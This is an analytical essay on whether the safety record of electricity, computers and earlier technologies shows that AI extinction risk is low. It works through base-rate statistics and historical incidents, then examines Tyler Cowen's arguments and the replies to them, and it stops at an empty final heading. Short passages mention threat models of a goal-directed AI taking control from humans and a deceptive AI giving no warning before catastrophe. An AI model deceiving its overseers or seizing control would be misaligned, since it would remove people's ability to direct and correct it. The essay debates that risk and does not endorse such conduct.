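# Appeals to the safety record of electricity and computing in arguments against AI extinction risk

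## The argument from past technologies and the terms it needs

An appeal to the record is an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause human extinction because earlier technologies of comparable importance did not. The simplest version is that electricity, computers and the internet transformed the world without ending it, and AI is another technology of that kind, so it probably will not end the world either. Economists, investors, computer scientists and experienced forecasters have published versions of this argument, some much more developed than others.

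The argument is inductive, projecting from past technologies to AI. Such reasoning is common and usually works, but its reliability depends on which past cases are chosen and how closely they resemble the new one. The three-step version assumes that its cases are well chosen and similar enough to AI. Its conclusion, that AI will "probably not" cause extinction, also includes no numerical estimate of the risk. A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance both fit that conclusion but would justify very different precautions.

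### Technologies, classes and levels of harm

Economists call electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy, that they keep improving, and that they prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set out these three features and suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as current ones. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the internet and electricity among its historical examples.

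Scholars disagree about how many general purpose technologies there have been. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, some researchers recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while others accept a much longer list. Their own definition is broad enough to include the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship and the laser. They also stress that membership is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, with no sharp date in between. This uncertainty matters for an appeal to the safety record because the number of past cases is the argument's main support. Economists also built the category to explain growth, and its definition does not include danger, so two technologies can both belong to it and differ enormously in the harm they could do.

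A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate the probability of an outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If the class is general-purpose technologies and the outcome is human extinction, the base rate is zero. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, defends starting from such figures, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

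The difficulty is that AI belongs to many classes at once. A reader commenting on the writer Richard Hanania's website proposed the class of intelligent species that gave rise to a smarter successor, and put the base rate of the successor wiping out its predecessor at about 100%. The comment's prehistory is rough, but it illustrates the difficulty. The commenter called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection has some force but is not fatal, since comparing the classes at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. For example, by one estimate that Freitas-Groff uses, half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape, on the reasoning that the other seven caused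 no such losses, lowers the figure to about 6%.

A base rate also needs a threshold, the level of harm at which a case counts as a failure. The threshold might be any deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, or extinction. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 forecasting tournament, organised by the institute, that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Its question on extinction also counted a fall in population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects treating the term as a synonym for extinction.

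Whether a technology has a good safety record can depend entirely on the threshold of harm. Electricity fails if the threshold is any deaths, but every technology ever invented, including nuclear weapons, passes if the threshold is extinction. Passing the extinction threshold therefore doesn't by itself show whether a technology is safe or we have just been lucky.

### Four claims that often travel together

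Writers who appeal to the past often run together four claims that need different evidence.

One of the four claims is that past technologies did not cause human extinction. This claim about outcomes is true, and it is the only one of the four that directly describes a safety record.

Another argument is that past fears about technology were mistaken. It relies on the record of the people who raised alarms, rather than the record of the technologies. *Existential risk I don't get it*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, endorses the view that a predictable moral panic follows each new technology, with examples such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. This history may be a reason to discount the next alarm, but it is a weak guide to whether a technology is safe, since people can fail to warn about a dangerous machine or raise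 alarms about a safe one. The harms feared in these examples were also far smaller than extinction. The argument that prophets of doom have always been wrong is closer to the debate over extinction. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post replying to that argument, grants that it is a legitimate induction but calls it a weak one, a naive extension of a historical trend.

Some writers claim instead that past technologies spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Electricity offers decent evidence for this. As Bekar and colleagues recount, people had been developing electricity and magnetism for at least 200 years before the telegraph used them in the early nineteenth century, and many later applications took further decades to develop. But if slow spread explains the clean record, the record reassures us about AI only to the extent that AI also spreads slowly, which is a separate question.

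The last claim is that stopping past technologies would have been a mistake. This is a policy judgement that weighs benefits against harms. It could be true of a technology that carried a real risk of disaster, because a risk can be worth taking or can turn out well. Someone can consistently believe that a ban on electricity in 1880 would have been a terrible error and that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone.

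Each of the last three claims may be worth defending, but each needs a further premise to bear on the probability of extinction. An author who argues from the safety of elevators to the survival of humanity has usually left that premise out.

### Five questions for any appeal to the record

The same five questions apply to every version of the argument:

1. Which technologies are in the sample, and who chose them? A list of household conveniences will look safer than one that includes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.
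2. What counts as a failure? The answer is the threshold, and authors often leave it unstated.
3. What does the author count? The unit might be a technology, a single invention, a year of use or a failed prediction.
4. What number follows? "Unlikely" can stand for anything from 30% down to almost nothing.
5. Why should the result carry over to AI? Someone has to argue for the likeness between AI and the older cases, because the count alone cannot establish it.

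### Reading a record of zero failures

Suppose an author has specified the sample, threshold and unit, and the record shows no failures in n cases. The simplest estimate of the risk in the next case is 0/n, or zero. Almost nobody accepts that reasoning in practice, since one safe flight does not prove that an aircraft can never crash. Statisticians have two standard ways to make a better estimate, and they answer different questions.

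The rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a best estimate. Understanding Uncertainty's *Laplace's law of succession*, a page by statisticians at Cambridge, derives it. Call the unknown chance of failure in each case p, and assume that before seeing any cases we considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of n safe cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a safe run makes high values of p less credible and low values more so. Averaging p over what remains gives

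estimated chance of failure in the next case = 1/(n + 2).

With ten safe cases, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest remembering the rule as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the real tally, then taking the proportion of failures.

The other method gives a ceiling. It looks for the highest risk that the safe run has not yet made implausible, where "implausible" means that a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

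95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten cases the bound is about 26%. If the true risk were 26% per case, ten safe cases in a row would happen about one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note in the medical journal BMJ, explains this calculation for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It also gives a shortcut for samples above 30, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases. For published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury, the bound ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

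| Safe cases (n) | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The row for three cases shows the simplest version of the argument, which counts only electricity, computers and the internet. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 cases, far more than the handful of general-purpose technologies that stricter scholars recognise.

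These percentages are not estimates of the risk from AI, and the upper bound in particular is not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when the numbers are used in further predictions or decisions. They prefer to include everything known about the problem in the prior, the analyst's starting assumption. They also note that different priors, each meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting recommendations when the record contains no events.

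After ten safe cases, Laplace's even spread gives an estimate of 8.3%. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and near 1 and gives 1/(2n + 2), or 4.5%. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) discusses how Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the hypothesis that a safe run will continue forever, however long it has already lasted. Applied to technology, the rule assumes from the start that this class of inventions can cause extinction. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives the hypothesis of an endless safe run a positive probability. If we start that probability at 50% and spread the other 50% evenly, as Laplace did, ten safe cases bring the estimate down to 1/144, or 0.7%. Three defensible starting points therefore give answers that differ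 by up to a factor of twelve on the same evidence. Someone who finds 8.3% absurdly high for extinction is probably drawing on knowledge from outside the record, which is reasonable, but then the record is not the main basis for their estimate.

The choice of what to count as one case can matter even more. From a timeline of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked out those that an observer at the time might have feared would cause extinction. They were counted as broad categories, as single inventions or by a rougher estimate, giving samples that appear from the arithmetic to range from about 7 to 81 cases. Depending on the count, the estimated chance of extinction within 50 years of such an invention ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, and the upper bound, at a stricter 99% level, ranged from 5.5% to 49%. Freitas-Groff calls the definition of a threatening invention subjective and suggests treating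 even the lower set of figures as something like a ceiling, because the calculation leaves out everything else we know about human survival.

*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this point further. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means extinction. After n safe draws, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m draws is black. If each year since the beginning of agriculture is a draw, the risk over the next century is 1%. Counting only the last 250 years raises it to 28%. If each draw is instead a billion dollars of economic output, the risk is 90%, because the model expects the coming century to produce far more than all the years since 1750. The post advises against taking these figures too literally. I think that is right,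 but the spread shows that a record of no failures can't be turned into a probability until someone defines what counts as a trial.

Both formulas also assume that the cases are comparable and independent. Cases are comparable if the same unknown risk applies to all of them, including the next one. This is roughly true of a surgeon repeating one operation, but much less obviously true of electric light and a system that can write its own software. Cases are independent if, given this risk, the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. But electricity helped make the computer possible, the computer made the internet possible, and all three developed in many of the same industries. Whatever kept one of them from disaster may well have protected the others. If so, their three safe outcomes are weaker evidence of safety than three unrelated ones would be, and a calculation that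 uses n = 3 overstates that evidence.

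## What electricity and computing have and have not done

The calculations above treated electricity and computers as safe, which is correct if failure means extinction. But both have killed people, and computers have also produced false warnings of nuclear attack, which do not appear in a count of deaths.

### Electricity

Electric lighting spread through American cities in the 1880s, and people soon began to die from it. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a crowd. Indoors the main danger was fire, because overheated or sparking wires could ignite buildings.

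Fire insurers paid for much of that damage, and they did much of the early safety work. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had examined installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897 a joint committee of insurers, electrical firms and other trades produced the first US National Electrical Code, which replaced several competing sets of rules. Since around 1970 the Code has required, in more and more places, a device that quickly cuts the power when current leaks to the ground, for example through a person's body.

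Electricity still kills people every year. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 5,348 workers killed by contact with electricity between 1980 and 1992, an average of 411 a year. In the 2010s the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded roughly 150 such deaths a year. Workplace deaths fell substantially while Americans' use of electricity grew, though the size of the fall is approximate because the two agencies count differently. Neither figure covers deaths at home.

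### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, displayed warnings of a massive Soviet missile launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

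The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency airborne command post, without the president. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter why the response stopped there, in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites, also working, showed nothing to match the display. Officers at the other command posts noticed such anomalies within a minute, and an emergency conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. Brown added that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. According to a later National Security Archive summary, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack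 was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. In a handwritten note on Brown's memo, reproduced in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Carter called the event "a serious mistake".

A faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, caused the false warnings of June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains how. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. The chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, and it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

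At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews were still ordered to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and some minutes later the Pentagon's screen also showed an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) puts the end of the alert 33 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find it, and the crews started their engines again.

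Officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the system as a whole worked, since people caught the machine's error, and they reject any suggestion that the United States came close to nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), however, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

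The senators are probably right about how far both episodes were from war. Nobody asked the president to make a decision in either one, and several checks would have had to fail together for war to start. But some of this reassurance depends on timing. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes part of the officers' scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials might have gone further if a false alert had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The human check was also less reliable than it sounds. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that officers had direct sensor data showing no attack and still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers.

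### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far more intense electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake at the keyboard and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the software could miss part of the correction. The machine would then fire the intense beam with no target in its path. A separate programming error caused the last of the overdoses.

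The hospitals and the manufacturer were slow to recognise the malfunctions. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985. That December it overdosed a woman, who developed striped burns on her hip and continued treatment. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged a malfunction in her case, or in an earlier one at the Kennestone hospital in Georgia, until people understood the later accidents. A tally of known malfunctions at the end of 1985 would therefore have missed at least two. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the accidents were never officially investigated, although they have been described as the worst in the 35-year history of medical accelerators.

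Coding errors of this kind are unusual. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as forgetting to provide for a particular situation. In those cases people are hurt even though the program works as specified.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. A program that compares or subtracts such dates gives wrong results when they span the turn of the century, because it treats 00 as earlier than 99. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives examples from well before 2000. The retailer Marks and Spencer is said to have rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. When Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999 as a test in 1997, the security system shut down and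 nobody could get in or out.

People feared that very many systems would fail at once. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites an estimate of about $100 billion for repairs in the United States. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion, the higher one from a *Newsweek* journalist. Little happened when the date arrived. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite worked less well than usual, and several places had trouble with their emergency telephone lines.

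The Senate committee judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the Y2K problem, agreed, arguing that private companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000).

The economist John Quiggin disagrees, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country confined its repairs to critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither suffered serious failures, nor did the many small businesses that had not prepared. Many organisations had also entered their 2000 financial year during 1999 without significant trouble, so there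 was evidence before the deadline that the danger was exaggerated.

The Senate committee defends the Y2K repairs against this comparison by suggesting that countries which started late learned from the leaders, rolled their computer clocks back, or kept extra staff ready to run things by hand. Quiggin replies that borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if, as the official account had it, people needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that if it did help, other countries should have saved money by doing the same. Quiggin also explains how sensible organisations could overspend. Managers who advised waiting risked being blamed for any failure, but if they advised repairs, they could credit them for a quiet New Year whether or not the repairs had made any difference.

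The comparison between countries is strong evidence against the predictions of collapse. One of the Senate committee's own figures also supports this conclusion. Late in 1999, testing lowered the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%. The comparison is much weaker evidence against repairing critical systems, because Italy repaired those too. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems and exempts a few systems that had to run continuously from the advice to wait and fix what broke.

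Neither of the main witnesses is neutral. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international year 2000 services, and Quiggin was already a published sceptic in 1999. Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research ever assessed the problem. Forecasters who cite the bug as a false alarm rely on a case whose explanation is still disputed.

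### What a count of outcomes leaves out

Electricity and computing have both killed people, but neither has caused human extinction or a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament defined it, the death of more than 10% of humanity. In 1980, when about 4.4 billion people were alive, such a catastrophe would have meant more than 440 million deaths. No electrical accident or overdose has come close to that number.

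The false warnings are different because they could have contributed to a nuclear war. At either of the high thresholds, 1979 and 1980 still count as years without a qualifying event, just like years with no false alarms. Had a war followed, someone compiling the record would have had to decide whether to count it against computing or against nuclear weapons, which do not appear on a list of electricity, computers and the internet.

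Hart and Goldwater's figures show how much the number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The warning system had three levels of conference, and only the highest brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 the command posts held 3,850 conferences at the lowest level, of which 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Four alarms went to the middle level, and none went to the highest. Two of the four came from computer faults, one from a falling rocket body and one from a Soviet training launch.

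| What counts as one safe case | Cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-level conference | 4 | 53% |
| Lowest-level conference on a possible threat | 147 | 2% |
| Any lowest-level conference | 3,850 | 0.08% |

The bounds come from applying the formula in the previous section to the chance that the next such event ends in a nuclear launch. None is a sensible estimate, since they ignore everything known about how officers checked the alarms. All of them describe the same eighteen months, yet the highest is more than 600 times the lowest. Most of the 3,850 conferences were routine and did little to test the safeguards. The four serious alarms tested them much harder but are a small sample.

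### The part that precautions played

The outcomes above resulted from both the technology and its precautions. If a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in each period and precautions stop 99% of disasters, the remaining chance is 0.1%. A technology with a 0.1% chance and no precautions would produce the same record, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the record.

Separating the effect of precautions from the safety of the technology itself requires a comparison in which the precautions differ and the technology stays much the same. Quiggin's comparison between Italy and the English-speaking countries is one attempt, and the Therac-25 offers a cleaner one. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that caused overdoses in the Therac-25 when operators corrected their entries quickly. But the Therac-20 also had independent hardware circuits that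 stopped the beam, so the error blew fuses and harmed nobody. The designers of the Therac-25 left those circuits out and relied on software. Anyone who judged the software by the Therac-20's clean record would have credited it with safety that the hardware provided. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson warns that software now often controls the hardware backups that remain.

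In most of these cases, the decisive precautions also came after the harm or the scare. The Electrical Code followed years of fires and deaths. After the 1979 warning, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million according to GAO. Until June 1980, it could not see what its equipment was sending to the other command posts. It then installed a display and changed the message format. The year 2000 bug is the exception, since its date was known decades ahead and the repairs came first. It is also the case where people still disagree about whether the precautions were needed.

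## Tyler Cowen on the printing press and electricity

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and co-writer of the blog Marginal Revolution, broadly thinks that earlier technologies were worth having even though they killed people. He used the history of technology twice in 2023 to answer people who fear extinction from AI, in a blog post in March and a Bloomberg column in November. He drew a different conclusion from that history in each, and did not say in either how often a major technology has ended in catastrophe.

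### The March 2023 post

Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) begins with the claim that most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change. Cowen expects AI to end the slow change and to cause large upheavals, good and bad. He compares it with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also counts the European wars of religion among the costs, but leaves open how much of this to blame on the press. He would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat" if he could run history again.

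Cowen judges only that the benefits of the printing press outweighed its harms. By his own account the press led to deaths, so it would fail a safety standard that allowed none.

Cowen uses this history mainly to argue that people cannot foresee what a radical technology will do. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of what was coming, he says, so nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction, like every other specific scenario, as a distant possibility. He also suggests that people grow gloomier the longer they reason about the question because destruction is easier to describe than a working future society.

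These examples are evidence about how well people forecast the effects of new technologies. If long-range forecasts usually fail, predictions of doom and predictions that all will be well both deserve less trust. The good outcome of printing doesn't restore trust in the optimistic predictions, because people learned of it only afterwards. An observer in 1450 who knew that the effects of printing were unforeseeable could not have known that they would be good on balance.

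Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge", but he supports this mostly with arguments other than the historical comparisons. He argues that the calm period is ending whatever Americans do, and that China may build the technology first if they wait. The editor's note that opens the Free Press reprint, Cowen (2023), adds the car and the internet to his examples and summarizes his point as being that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". That is a fair reading of the essay's ending, but a technology that can't be stopped could still be lethal.

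### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of inferring safety from ignorance. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander gave the example of astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and hardly anybody would find that reassuring.

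Alexander suggests a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, which is that the base rate is low because none of the hundred major inventions since farming began killed everyone. Against this, Alexander sets the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, the same alternative reference class that Hanania's commenter proposed. The count of a hundred inventions is Alexander's, and Cowen gives none. Even with a hundred safe cases, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next invention kills everyone at about 1%, which is a very large risk of extinction.

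Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so its probability must be small. Alexander replies that anyone can shrink a probability calculated this way by inventing more futures, and that the futures on such a list are not equally likely. I find this a convincing reply to Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant. Many different events could kill everyone, so the total probability of extinction could be high even if each event is unlikely.

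The last possibility Alexander considers is a rule that treats an unproven danger as zero. He compares this to the reasoning of doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and fairly complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. His own rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty is weaker. It works only if we divide the future into two outcomes. Dividing it into three would give each a third, so the rule has the same problem as counting scenarios.

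Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and shares much of Cowen's enthusiasm for technology, disputes the comparison itself. He agrees that the printing press and nearly every other invention were good, and thinks most technologies that societies have suppressed were good too. He would extend Cowen's reasoning to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but not to systems more capable than people. Earlier inventions increased the power of humans, who still chose the goals. A system that is smarter and faster than people, can copy itself and has its own goal could take that choice away.

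On this view, extinction does not depend on a long chain of particular events, so Cowen's point about specific scenarios does not apply. Mowshowitz adds that such broad predictions can succeed. For example, someone watching early humans master fire could have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals, without foreseeing anything else about history.

Mowshowitz also argues that Cowen's agnosticism should lead to pessimism. Most possible arrangements of the world contain nothing that people value, so if we really knew nothing, we should expect a bad result. This argument has the same weakness as Alexander's 50%, because engineers train and test AI systems and discard versions that behave badly, rather than picking one at random from all possible systems. Mowshowitz's point about the difference in ability is stronger, and the remaining disagreement is about whether people will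 continue to direct AI. The history of the printing press can't settle that, because presses never acted on their own.

### The November 2023 column

The Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished, appeared after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Cowen tries to reassure readers that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war and the other existential risks humanity faces. This is the closest he comes to estimating the risk, but the comparison doesn't give a specific probability because those risks differ enormously in likelihood.

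Cowen now covers the history in a single sentence, writing that printing and electricity had "pluses and misuses" but that stopping or even slowing either one would have been a mistake. He no longer mentions unpredictability here, and he uses the examples to support a judgment about policy, which by itself gives no probability of extinction.

The verdict also omits the precautions people took with electricity. The insurers' testing and the National Electrical Code must have delayed some installations and made others more expensive. If that counts as slowing down, the history supports some of it. Cowen might not object, since he ends the column by encouraging work on AI safety.

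The column's other arguments don't depend on the history. The most substantial is that AI will probably lower existential risk overall, because humanity already faces many dangers and better science is the way to limit them. Cowen concedes that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but expects it to help with defences and cures too. He also admits that nobody has a scientific way of measuring the net effect.

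How much AI could help depends on which dangers it reduces. Our species has lived with natural hazards for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If each century counts as one safe case, the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an upper bound of 0.1% per century on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together. If AI removed that risk completely but added a 1% chance of extinction this century, the total risk would still rise by at least 0.9 percentage points. To lower the total, AI would have to make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other man-made disasters much less likely, and the record for those is too short to give a useful bound.

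The calculation covers only extinction, but Cowen is also considering disasters that would wreck civilisation and leave survivors, which are presumably more likely. His claim about the net effect may well be right, but it is a forecast of a radical new technology's long-run effects, and in March he had written that nobody can make such forecasts.

Cowen also objects that the pessimists lack the kind of peer-reviewed literature that supports warnings about climate change. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions and precise figures, but a weak reason to think the risk is low, because a thin literature may only mean that few people have studied the problem, as when the coronavirus first appeared. Cowen also cites no peer-reviewed research for his own claim that AI lowers risk.

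Neither argument depends on Cowen's comparisons to printing and electricity, and neither does his argument from market prices. Cowen does need the comparisons to justify treating a halt to AI like a halt to electricity. They support his assertion that AI is just the latest in a long series of technological challenges, which Mowshowitz denies.

### What market prices can reveal

Cowen argues that a serious risk of doom would show up in the prices of shares and other assets, and that it does not. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) says markets are an appealing place to look because they combine the beliefs of many investors who are risking their own money. In the column, Cowen reports that investors in late 2023 were not demanding unusually high returns for taking risks. He says a pessimist could bet on falling or unstable prices and collect during the bad period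 before the end. When he asks pessimists whether they have changed their investments, they almost always say they have not.

At a 2024 conference, some pessimists told Cowen that market prices would not fall before an AI catastrophe, because a deceptive AI would give no warning. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen replies that they are predicting their own failure to persuade. If prices never fall in advance, then neither events nor arguments will have convinced any more investors, and he takes that as a sign of a weak argument.

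In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the political commentator Matthew Yglesias replies that people worried about AI expect it to become enormously powerful and think this carries some chance of extinction. The first belief dominates their investment decisions, so they advised Yglesias to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their financial advice looks so much like the optimists'.

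A hypothetical investor gives AI a 10% chance of suddenly killing everyone, a 60% chance of doubling share prices and a 30% chance of leaving them unchanged. Money is useless in the first case, so only the other two affect the choice, and across those two, shares do better than a bet against them. Raising the 10% to 40% while keeping the other two in proportion doesn't change the choice. The 2024 argument therefore fails for sudden extinction, because people who start to worry about it might buy shares too. An investor who expects to die soon does have less reason to save, and if many people felt that way, interest rates would rise. But people who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, so we couldn't tell from high rates which future investors expected.

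Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after the journalist Tom Chivers had made a similar point about useless money. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) advises worried people to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a crash. Cowen thinks that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a crash well before everyone dies. He suspects that people don't buy the options because deep down they don't expect things to go that badly.

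This answers Chivers if the crash comes first, but it may still be a poor purchase. Suppose an option returns 20 times its cost in a crash, which at a fair price implies a 5% chance of a crash each year. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 10% over the next twenty years, and expects a crash first in half of those cases, would raise that 5% to about 5.25%. To them, the option is worth about 5% more than the fair price. Sellers of crash insurance generally charge well above its average payout, so the buyer could expect to lose money. Declining to buy is therefore only weak evidence that such a person is insincere, though it is stronger evidence for someone who expects a visible disaster within a few years.

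Calm market prices are evidence against a disaster that would damage companies early and leave investors time to spend their profits from betting on it, but they are very little evidence about a disaster that is sudden or follows a boom.

### Acting without a probability

The March post is better read as advice about what to do when nobody can estimate the risk than as a claim that the risk is low, which is how Alexander takes it. People can imagine futures in which AI destroys humanity, others in which it saves humanity, and others in which a country that rejects AI declines. If nobody can weigh these against each other, no single one should determine policy. It makes more sense to act on what we can see, such as near-term benefits, faults that engineers can fix, and rivals who will keep developing AI whatever we do.

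The column fits this reading well. Cowen wants people to stop asking how probable doom is and ask instead, "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" He answers that we should make AI better and safer. Through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, he has also funded some research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

As a rule for action this is consistent, and someone who put extinction at 20% could accept it. But for the same reason it offers no comfort about the risk, since it recommends the same course at 20% as at 0.001%. It also depends on the premise that nobody can usefully slow AI down. If a delay were possible and people would learn something from it, ignorance would be a reason to wait, because extinction is irreversible. (Alexander has argued elsewhere that even a favourable bet is a bad one if it stakes everything.)

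Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejects the choice between shutting AI down and just going ahead. He proposes a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the US effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Cowen also supports alignment work, but he rules out an international slowdown because, he argues, governments that can't revive the World Trade Organization won't agree about AI. The history of printing has no bearing on this judgement about diplomacy in 2023.

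### Cowen's statements in 2026

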